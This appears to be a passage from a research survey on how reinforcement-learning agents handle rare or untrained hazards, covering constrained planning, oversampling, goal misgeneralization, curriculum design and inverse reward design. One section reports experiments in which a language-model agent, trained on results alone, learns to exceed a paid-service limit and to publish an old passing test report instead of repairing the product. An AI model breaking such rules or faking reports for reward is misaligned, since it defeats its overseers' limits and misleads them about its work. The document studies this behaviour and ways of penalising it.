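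Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, show what this can cost. In their worked example, a planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and may break a safety limit at most 5% of the time. There are three options:

- A risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks the limit 60% of the time.
- A cautious plan earns 0.8, and breaks the limit never in A and 10% of the time in B.
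- Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks the limit.

If the 5% limit applies to the average, the cautious plan is best in both situations and earns 0.80. If it applies to each situation, the planner must stand down in B, and average earnings fall to 0.55. That caution is justified if 10% is unacceptable in B.

A planner becomes too cautious when it has to learn the risks. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the limit at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A learner that avoids the plan never runs those trials, so it stands down everywhere, earning 0.30 and never breaking the limit.

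For a 2% limit, the number of clean trials needed rises to 149. If one level in a hundred has a staircase, a team that draws levels at random must draw about 14,900 to get 149 with stairs.

Bagci and colleagues also compared seven learning methods in a wargame simulator, giving each 8,000 training missions across five scenarios. One method that capped the average could meet its budget and still break the limit almost four times as often as allowed in a single scenario. Their own method restricts the agent to plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough. It was the only one whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, and it earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained methods. It trained on all five scenarios, so the result does not extend to scenarios outside its training.

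#### Planning for the worst case

Designers can also set a range for an uncertain quantity and train for the worst case within it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as maximising return under the least favourable rules in a given set. Suppose the designers know only that the shortcut causes harm in 0.2% to 2% of crossings, and that each harm is as bad as losing 1,000 points. At 2%, the shortcut is on average 10 points worse than going round, so the robot always goes round. If the true rate is 0.2%, it forgoes an average of 8 points per run. A wider range makes the robot more cautious, but the method doesn't protect against hazards the designers didn't think to include.

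#### Showing the hazard more often

Oversampling makes rare hazards more frequent in training than in use. *FIRE* (2022) uses it for rare failures in computer networks, and weights each sample by its true probability divided by its training probability. Suppose 2% of crossings in use lead to harm, and the simulator raises this to 20%. Each harmful crossing then has a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and each harmless one 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. The robot experiences ten times as many accidents in training, but the weights cancel this increase, so the required penalty is still 500.

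Oversampling doesn't make the robot too cautious if the samples are weighted correctly. Without those weights, any penalty above 50 points is enough to deter it. If the harm is really worth 100 points, a penalty that matches it will make the robot refuse a shortcut that gains 8 points on average.

Correct weights require the hazard's true frequency, which designers often don't know. They also restore the true average, which can hide failures on a rare hazard. If half of the training levels have staircases, compared with 1% in use, each of those levels has a weight of 0.02. The robot that drives down all of the staircases then has a weighted cost of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is still under the cap of 0.02. Oversampling therefore works best with a separate limit for levels with stairs, since it supplies the trials needed to check that limit.

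The method also needs a simulator in which designers can set the dangerous condition directly. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assumes this control for "significant rare events", which are improbable conditions that greatly affect the return. Replaying old accidents is a weaker substitute. Some of Tetteh and Fleming's failed navigation methods did this by drawing a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost.

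### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies the hazard of a language-model agent breaking a rule, such as a limit on the use of an outside service. The instructions state the rule every time, but the reward depends only on results.

Shen builds each task from a small simulated system with exact rules. In one family of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs on a local machine or through a limited number of paid requests to an outside service. The simulation records requests over the limit but does not block them, so the agent can get more work done by breaking the rule. In another family, the agent repairs a product and publishes a test report. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can raise its score by publishing an old passing report without repairing anything.

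A task qualifies only if the agent can reach the basic goal without breaking a rule and some rule-breaking solution earns more than every compliant one. Shen checks both conditions by running example solutions through the agent's own tools. Shen calls a run a certified profitable violation if it breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant run could. A language model then writes each task as a workplace scenario. Many tasks also have a second version with the same work and reward but a larger allowance, which makes the same extra requests legitimate.

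#### How often violations arise

Training Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the task reward alone raised profitable violations on the report task from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. On nine service-request tasks, they rose from none in 36 attempts to 32. The agent also did more real work on the service tasks, which made its progress look genuine, but its repairs on the report task got worse.

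Shen then varied the share of conflict tasks, in which breaking the rule increases the reward. The remaining tasks were matched versions in which the larger allowance made the extra requests legitimate. With equal training, the rate of profitable violations on new service tasks was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks were conflicts and 81.3% when all were. On a second family of tasks, which involve allocating a budget over time, the rates were 25.0% and 37.5%.

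Cutting conflict tasks to a quarter of the training mixture delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. After 128 training updates, they reached 97.9% on service tasks and 83.3% on allocation tasks. The twins did little to prevent this, since heavy use of the service was permitted and rewarded in them. Adding more of a hazard to training makes behaviour worse if the reward favours entering it. Shen tested no share below about a quarter, so these results do not show what happens when conflicts make up 1% of training.

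#### What a penalty changes

The remedy was a fixed penalty for any run that broke a rule. If the best rule-breaking run earns V_s and the best compliant run earns V_c, the compliant run scores highest once the penalty exceeds V_s − V_c. In one task, a rule-breaking run earned 0.91 and the best compliant run earned 0.87, so the penalty had to exceed 0.04. Shen set it to 1. A checking program detected every violation, so Shen did not need to scale up the penalty to make up for missed ones.

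On service tasks with a restricted allowance, agents trained with the penalty from the start committed profitable violations in none of 48 attempts, compared with 70.8% of attempts for agents trained on the task reward alone. The agents trained with the penalty also showed little excess caution. When the allowance was larger, they legitimately used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts and scored 0.965 for real work, against 0.999 for agents trained without the penalty and 0.834 for the original model.

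Adding the penalty late was less effective. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break rules, both with and without the penalty. On service tasks, the agent broke rules in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty and 44 of 48 without it.

#### How far safety and violations transfer

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which an agent broke any rule, whether or not this was profitable. Only the first row uses the kind of task and rule the agents trained on.

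| Test | Original model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New service tasks, familiar rule | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| Service tasks with a separate limit for each account | 34.4 | 81.3 | 15.6 |
| Product release where the evidence rules change midway | 32.8 | 46.9 | 10.9 |
| Release with changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 57.8 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Allocation tasks, after training only on reports | 62.9 | 74.2 | 62.9 |

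Learned safety carried over well to a new form of the usage limit and to one quite different rule about evidence, but only weakly when several rules changed together. In the last row, the agent trained with the penalty broke rules exactly as often as the original model, so its advantage over the other agent came from avoiding the harm that training on the task reward had added. It committed slightly fewer profitable violations than the original model (27.4% against 32.3%).

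Learned violations also spread, but less evenly. Training on the task reward alone increased rule-breaking in the changing-evidence and allocation tests, but not in the test that combined changing evidence with changing permissions. On 25 games from an outside benchmark, the share of attempts automatically flagged for cheating rose from 32% to 68%, but Shen presents these games as illustrations, so the figures are not a general rate.

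These results count against the strictest form of the coverage claim, since agents obeyed an evidence rule more often after being penalized for breaking a different rule. However, the results come from one small model, and most comparisons use a single trained agent per method, so another training run might give different figures. Shen also had a perfect checker because the simulation recorded everything relevant to its rules. Outside such a simulation, designers can penalize only the violations they can detect.

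## Experiments with hazards that training shows rarely or in other places

An agent can run into a hazard that its training included and penalised correctly if the hazard has since moved. Leike and colleagues tested this with a gridworld in which the agent crosses a bridge over a lake of lava to reach its goal. The bridge stays in one place throughout training, then lies one square higher or lower in the test. After a million training steps, the average test return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, even though the researchers had discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs. A run that reaches the goal in ten steps earns 40 points, so most test runs must have failed. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

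This result is less surprising given that an agent trained on only one map can score perfectly by memorising a list of moves, without learning what lava looks like. Leike and colleagues say the test would be much easier if the agent had trained on many versions of the map. They suggest two ways to pass it after training on only one. The agent could watch for lava at every step, or follow the route that stays furthest from the lava on the training map, so that a small shift does no harm.

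*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent's policy is a decision tree that people can read. The lava and the goal stayed in the same places throughout training. The policy solved that level but had evidently not learned to avoid lava and reach the goal wherever they were.

### A thousand grids with lava in them

Average returns also mix harmless failures with harmful ones, since an agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps loses 100 points without touching the lava. Kenton and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately and trained on many levels instead of one. Each level is a 5-by-5 grid with one lava square and one goal square. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, entering the lava loses 1, and a run that lasts 50 steps ends with 0. After training, the agent gets a single attempt at each unseen grid. These test grids come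 from the same distribution as the training grids, so lava is no more common and looks the same, but the arrangements are new.

Kenton and colleagues recorded how often the agent reached the goal and how often it entered the lava, and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure. Their basic algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), trains a neural network to estimate the return from each possible move, then makes the move with the highest estimate. After training on 1,000 grids, it still entered lava on new ones. Agents that missed the goal often ended up in the lava rather than running out of time.

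The agent saw the whole grid in one version of the task and only the squares around it in another, where it uncovered the rest as it moved. Seeing the whole grid helped agents reach the goal on more unseen levels, but they entered the lava about as often. A team that measured only success would have concluded that the extra information made the agent better at both reaching the goal and avoiding lava.

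A thousand grids is a small sample even for a world this simple, since one agent, one lava square and one goal can be placed on an open 5-by-5 grid in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhang and others in which agents generalized perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 of them, though those experiments did not measure safety. Training on more grids might well have removed the lava failures too. But 10,000 different open 5-by-5 grids would come close to showing the agent every arrangement, which is impossible for a real building.

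Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the agent safer without adding training levels. One method used an ensemble of nine networks trained separately from different starting weights. The agent averages their value estimates for each move and picks the move with the highest average. If one network wrongly values a step into lava at +0.9 and the other eight value it at −0.5, the average is (0.9 − 4.0)/9 ≈ −0.34, so the estimate stays negative despite the one network's error.

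Another remedy was a blocking classifier, a separate network that vetoes dangerous moves:

1. During training, the researchers store each situation and move, with a label for whether the move caused a catastrophe.
2. Once the agent is trained, they train the classifier to predict the probability of a catastrophe from the situation and the move.
3. In use, the classifier checks the agent's preferred move. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, such as 50%, the agent tries its next choice. If no move passes, the run ends.

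Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes in the grids, even when the agent had trained on very few of them. A blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, says that the changes did not reduce the share of grids solved. But the paper reports that with more than 100 training grids, an agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker blocked too many safe moves.

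### When the harm comes several steps later

The ensembles no longer helped much in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every danger except lava and trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. Five agents that voted on each action, or averaged their preferences, fell into lava about as often as one agent alone, though they did slightly better with 10 training levels.

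In the grids, the agent enters the lava one step after choosing the fatal move. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent cannot change course in the air, so it has to learn which of its earlier actions caused the harm. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why catastrophes were harder to reduce in CoinRun. They report no test of the blocker there, but they note that it can only stop actions taken just before the harm.

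OATML suggests another reason, which is that an ensemble may act inconsistently from one step to the next. Suppose two agents can both clear a lava pit, one by jumping early and the other by taking a run-up and jumping late. If the vote goes to one agent at one step and the other at the next, the character may jump from a point that neither would have chosen.

The rewards also differed between the two experiments. In the grids, the agent lost one point for touching lava and nothing for running out of time, whereas in CoinRun it lost 5 points for either falling into a pit or running out of time. Apart from any discounting, the CoinRun agent therefore had nothing to gain by stopping at the edge of a pit, even when it was likely to fall. The researchers nevertheless counted stopping as acceptable and falling as a catastrophe. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the rewards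 instead of the delay, and the experiments do not separate the two.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall, so that a person could intervene. Each PPO agent has a critic, the part of the network that estimates future return. The researchers built an alarm from the average of the five critics' estimates and the spread between them. After training on 10 levels, the spread improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, and less after training on more levels. A warning one step ahead is of little use when the agent committed to the jump several steps earlier.

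### A coin that always lies at the end

In these lava experiments, every training level contains the hazard. Other researchers have varied how often training includes the situation that matters. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a test of generalization with a practically unlimited supply of levels. The obstacles vary from level to level, but the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right while avoiding obstacles does as well as one that looks for the coin.

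Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The agents had not learned to distinguish fetching the coin from going right, because both had the same result in every training level.

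Missing a coin harms nobody, so the experiment is only an analogy for hazards. The analogy is close, though, because the delivery robot that slows down only at the ends of corridors has learned the same kind of shortcut.

Tests for such shortcuts need a baseline, because an agent can do the right thing by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the intended goal. The paper attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and reports that the agent ran on past coins it had missed. Similarly, a robot might avoid most staircases in a test only because they were not on its route.

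#### How much variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels meant that far fewer agents ran past the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced the number further. Going right was still rewarded in the other 98% of levels, but 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 levels, so the agents had plenty of evidence that the coin could be elsewhere.

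In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. This is evidence that training need not include every arrangement.

Results in mazes were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top-right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Larger regions improved results in mazes where the cheese was placed at random, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later ran a similar test in which some training levels had the cheese in a square region around one corner. Standard training gave poor results for every region size. Training with variation near the usual position helped at distant positions in one game but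 not reliably in another, and it took testing to find this out.

#### What the agent had learned instead

To find out which shortcut the CoinRun agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was visible. Yet the agent ran through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. The agent's policy had learned to go right and its critic had learned to value the wall, so the two had different proxies.

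This is a problem for alarms like the one Kenton and colleagues built, which depend on the critics. If all the critics have learned to value the same irrelevant feature, they may all assign a high value to a dangerous state.

A shortcut can also arise when no single feature always gives the right answer. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Some also tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were already carrying.

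### Three ways to choose training levels

Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between zero and 2%, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as low as 0.001% and compared three ways of choosing levels. Below, "decisive levels" means the distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

Domain randomization is the simplest of the three:

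1. Draw a fresh batch of levels at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Run the current policy in them and record the results.
3. Update the policy to make successful actions more likely, then start again with new levels.

If 1% of the distribution consists of decisive levels, about 1% of the agent's experience does too, however badly the agent does in them.

In unsupervised environment design, a teacher program instead chooses levels according to a score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomization is the special case in which every level gets the same score. The other two methods use regret as the score.

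Prioritized level replay, or PLR, keeps a store of promising levels. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used had room for 4,096 and alternated at random between two kinds of round:

1. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the same fixed distribution and runs the policy in them without training. It estimates the regret in each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
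2. In the other rounds, it picks levels from the store, mostly those with high regret, and trains the policy on them. It then updates their regret estimates.

If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, a decisive level will have high regret and stay in the store. The agent will then train on that level repeatedly until the regret falls.

After each training round, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It estimates the regret in these new versions and keeps the ones with high estimates. This lets it create variations on a decisive level it already has, whereas PLR depends on the random draw to supply another.

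### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The table lists the usual levels, the decisive levels, and roughly how common decisive levels had to be for domain randomization to work.

| Maze | Usual level | Decisive level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
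| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

At lower shares, agents trained with domain randomization still did well on the usual levels, but in decisive levels they competently went to the corner, reached the dish or collected too many keys.

These failures can occur even when an agent trains on many decisive levels. In Cheese in the Corner, training lasted 200 million steps, with 128 steps in each batch for each level, so an agent saw about 1.56 million levels. Domain randomization still failed when 1% of them, about 15,600, were decisive. A report that the agent had practised on 15,000 examples of a hazard arrangement would sound reassuring, even though the other 99% of training had rewarded the shortcut.

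The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were decisive, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values did best, working in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried. At 0.001%, a random draw of 1.56 million levels contains only about 16 decisive ones. ACCEL could make many more from these because its edits changed the walls and the starting point but kept the cheese away from the corner.

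Training runs in the two cheese mazes took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with domain randomization, because estimating regret requires extra runs that do not train the policy. The added time is small compared with what a fiftyfold increase in the number of random levels would require, but it could matter more in a slow, realistic simulator.

An agent could still be unsafe in some places even when average results improved. The researchers tested one trained agent for each method and share in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Some agents had blind spots, meaning positions where they did badly although they succeeded in others. With a hazard such as stairs, the robot might fail to detect them beside one particular doorway.

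#### Why the thresholds are not constants

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish depended on details unrelated to the task. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, and six of them showed the dish's position while only one showed the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers included each position only once, all the methods became fairly robust even at small shares. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail.

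Longer training also helped, as expected from the theorem about ordinary training. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of training levels were decisive, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The threshold therefore depends on the agent, the length of training and how the world is presented to the agent. A hazard with a heavy penalty might also need a smaller share of training than misplaced cheese, because each mistake would reduce the return more. The maze experiments didn't test this, since no maze had a penalty for entering a dangerous square.

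### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in a level. In a small maze, a program can work this out from the shortest paths. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that exact calculation is infeasible in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use substitutes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in the level.

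This substitute failed in Keys and Chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the best policy opens them all, for a return of about 3. If the agent has never opened more than one and still opens one, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is about 2. The level looks mastered, so the estimate gives no reason to keep it. The decisive levels had so few chests that the agent was unlikely to get a high return by luck.

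With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in that maze than domain randomization, whose random sampling kept giving the agent a small share of decisive levels. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have worsened its results, since the poor estimates affected it even more than they affected PLR. The same could happen with a hazard that an agent has never handled well, because the estimate would be lowest where the agent most needs practice.

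Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. For most of the shares they tried in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the store were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn levels. The agents learned little and did badly even on the usual levels.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a learnability score instead of regret estimates. The score favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This is a sensible way to build skill, but it could leave an entrenched shortcut uncorrected. A robot that drives down the stairs every time never solves that level, so the level would score as too hard to be worth practising. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether learnability methods prevent goal misgeneralization.

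### Levels that the random draw never supplies

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a usual level into a decisive one. ACCEL therefore failed like the other methods if the random draw never supplied a decisive level to copy.

The researchers then let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place, or switch between many keys and many chests. With these edits, it filled its store with decisive levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the original distribution contained no such levels. No one had to identify the decisive levels, because ACCEL tried many edits and kept those that exposed high regret.

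Performance also depended on which edits were allowed. In another variant, the last edit reset the level's type according to the original proportions. If 1% of the original levels were decisive, an edited copy of a decisive level had a 99% chance of becoming a usual one. This variant did worse than the version in the main experiments, which could not turn usual levels into decisive ones but could preserve the decisive levels it found.

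This agrees with the theorem about minimax regret. Designers can leave a dangerous arrangement out of their sample of levels if an editor can create it, for example by moving a staircase next to an office door. But the success at a share of zero is evidence only about new arrangements of familiar things, because the cheese was in every maze from the start.

### From small agents to pretrained models

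Most of these experiments are too dated to show what agents can do now. The lava map dates from 2017, the 5-by-5 grids from 2019 and the first coin experiments from 2021. All used small networks that began with no knowledge of the world. Later studies replicated the main effect and measured it more finely, but they also used small agents in simple mazes.

Brown and Young ran the largest follow-up by number of agents, extending their study of object preferences to 298 agents by adding distractors, objects that appeared in training but earned no reward. They found that the order of training matters as well as its content. If two successive goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order could significantly change what the agent pursued.

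This suggests that a hazard's share of training may not be enough to predict the result. Suppose a robot first learns to slow down at the ends of corridors, then trains on staircases, most of which are also at the ends of corridors. It may come to rely even more on the corridor and learn little about the stairs. Training on the same number of staircase levels at the start, with the stairs in varied places, might have worked better. Brown and Young did not test hazards, so this is a conjecture, but a team could easily check it by training two agents with the stages in opposite orders.

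Brown and Young's model, which predicts agents' choices from their training history, also worked for kinds of history it had not been fitted on. Engineers might eventually use such a model to decide which shortcuts to test for. So far, though, agents' preferences have differed between experiments. Brown and Young's agents mostly favoured shape, but those trained by Langosco and colleagues favoured colour. After learning to reach a yellow line, they chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

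Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the share of decisive levels while keeping the maze, the reward and the network the same, so the share must have caused the change in behaviour. There is no obvious reason why a larger model would be immune, since it too would lose little reward by ignoring a rare situation. But the thresholds of 1% and 10% could be far too low or far too high for a large pretrained model.

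Such a model might need only a few examples, because its pretraining text already covers stairs and falls. It might also start with stronger habits than a maze agent, which could survive a small share of corrective levels. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same pretrained model with the share of corrective levels varied from 0.001% to 10%, and count failures separately for each kind of hazard.

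## Experiments with hazards absent from training

The lava, coins and cheese in the experiments so far all appeared somewhere in training. If a kind of hazard never appears there, as with the red floor, an agent may still be able to stay safe without knowing whether the hazard is dangerous. To do this, the delivery robot has to recognise that whoever wrote its reward did not consider red floors, and it needs another route. This is the best argument that agents can cope with hazards absent from training, and inverse reward design is its most explicit form.

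### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot she expects to drive over grass and dirt. The reward favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Alice hasn't thought of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava. The researchers propose that the robot instead treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, given the environment she wrote it for.

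The designer's penalty for grass changed the robot's route in training, so it is good evidence that she would rather the robot avoid grass. A penalty for lava would have changed nothing, because the training world had no lava. The fact that she left it out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot crossing lava.

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a reward by a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as its number of steps or of grass squares. The return of a route is each weight times the matching count, added up. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average feature counts of the routes that her reward produces there. The probability that w is the true objective is then

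P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The terms are these:

- P(w) is the prior probability that Alice wants w.
- w·φ̃ is the return that the robot's training behaviour would earn if w were the true objective.
- β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At β = 0 her choice is random and carries no information. At high values, she almost always picks a reward that produces good behaviour in training.
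- Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without it, an objective that gives every route a high return would look probable for that reason alone.

#### A worked posterior

Suppose the delivery robot's training building has grey tiles and carpet but no red floor. The robot's designers subtract 1 point per step and 2 more for each carpet square. The robot can reach the office in 4 steps, 3 of them on carpet, or in 7 steps on tiles. The written reward is −10 for the carpet route and −7 for the tile route, so the robot keeps to the tiles.

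The true objective may or may not include the extra penalty for carpet, and it may or may not deduct 100 points for crossing red floor, so there are four possible objectives. Suppose all four are equally probable at first, the designers choose their reward from the same four, and β = 1. The robot crosses the tiles under both rewards that penalize carpet and crosses the carpet under the other two.

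If the designers mind carpet, the probability that they write this reward is e⁻⁷ / (2e⁻⁷ + 2e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.476. If they don't, the carpet route is really worth −4, and the probability is e⁻⁷ / (2e⁻⁷ + 2e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.024.

| Possible true objective | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet costs extra, red floor is harmless | 25% | 47.6% |
| Carpet costs extra, red floor is harmful | 25% | 47.6% |
| Carpet costs nothing extra, red floor is harmless | 25% | 2.4% |
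| Carpet costs nothing extra, red floor is harmful | 25% | 2.4% |

The robot now assigns a 95% probability that its designers mind carpet. It still assigns a 50% probability that red floor is harmful, even though the written reward includes no penalty for it. Inverse reward design had no information about red floors to extract, but it kept the robot from treating a missing penalty as a penalty of zero.

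To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample objectives from the posterior and have the robot choose the route whose lowest value across them is highest. Crossing the red strip takes 3 steps, so it is worth −3 or −103, depending on the objective. The way round is worth −7 in either case, so the robot goes round.

A robot that averaged over the objectives would also go round here, but if the prior probability of harm were 1%, it would cross, as before. A worst-case planner would still go round if red floor were harmful under at least one sampled objective, which has a 63% chance of happening with 100 draws. The method therefore depends on a prior that gives harm enough probability and on a sample large enough to include it.

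### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava, comparing one that took the written reward literally with others that used inverse reward design.

Calculating Z̃ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. One version of the method therefore used a finite sample of rewards, and another treated the training behaviour as if it were β expert demonstrations.

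The four conditions differed in what the robot could observe:

- **Lava indicator.** The robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including one for lava that was never active in training. Its written weights were random.
- **Two sensors.** Each sensor supplied three features, for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.
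- **Raw readings.** Each square produced 50 noisy numbers, and nothing identified the terrain. The designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples, with values of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- **Classifier.** The designer trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the same three values to the labels.

With the lava indicator, the robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava reliably. With two sensors, they headed for the target that both sensors agreed on. They did about as well with the raw readings, although these had no separate feature for lava and the formula gave it an arbitrary value. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the lava rates in a bar chart without giving percentages.

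The result on raw readings is the most impressive of the four. It can happen if, for example, a sensor measures brightness and shine but no floor in training is shiny. The weight on shine then has no effect on training behaviour, so it is as uncertain in the posterior as in the prior. Shiny red resin could be worth −100 or +100, so a worst-case planner avoids it even if nobody thought of resin in advance.

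But if the resin is dull and exactly as bright as the tiles, every objective gives it the same value as a tile, and the robot crosses it as readily as a tile. A classifier makes this failure more common because it gives unfamiliar readings a familiar label before the inference begins. If it labels one lava square in ten as the target, a map with 20 lava squares has an 88% chance of containing at least one false target.

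#### Where the method breaks down

A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Such a planner also needs a reference point to compare its options with. If the reference point is staying in place, a very uncertain robot will not move. In a preliminary comparison, the planner did best when the reference point was the robot's behaviour in training. The researchers suspect that this worked because the test maps still offered routes much like those in training. A building where every floor is new would offer no such routes.

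The true objective must also be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only linear rewards, and say the method would probably fail if Lavaland encoded terrain as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of three colours is unlikely to express what Alice wants.

With this design, including a hazard in training without penalizing it can be worse than leaving it out. Suppose the designers forget to penalize carpet, although they would rather the robot avoid it. The robot takes the carpet route in training, and the same calculation then gives a 95% probability that carpet is acceptable, or 99.99% with β = 3. The box in Leike and colleagues' gridworld would cause the same error, because it was present in every run and the reward ignored it.

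Later work, including *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the assumption that designers choose a reward that works nearly as well as possible in training. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments, and the robot combines the evidence from all of them. A designer can then deal with carpet in one building and ramps in another. If none of the buildings has red floors, the robot remains as uncertain about them as before.

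### Charging for large or irreversible effects

Another design keeps the written reward and adds a general penalty for changing the environment. The robot can avoid breaking a glass display case without information about the case's value, as long as it can predict that it couldn't repair it.

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for the states it can no longer reach, compared with some baseline. Suppose the delivery robot can stand in 20 places and the case is either whole or broken, which makes 40 states. The robot can reach all 40 while the case is whole, but only 20 once it is broken. If the penalty for losing every state is 30 points, the penalty for breaking the case is 15. A fall into lava would end nearly all further movement, so its penalty would be close to 30.

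Attainable utility preservation uses a set of extra goals that have nothing to do with the task. It compares how well the agent could pursue each goal after an action and after doing nothing:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the expected return on extra goal i and n is the number of goals. Suppose the goals are reaching the lift and recharging. If driving onto soft resin cuts the robot's prospects from 0.9 to 0.3 on the first and from 0.8 to 0.4 on the second, the penalty is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. Improvements count as well, so the robot also pays for making itself much more capable.

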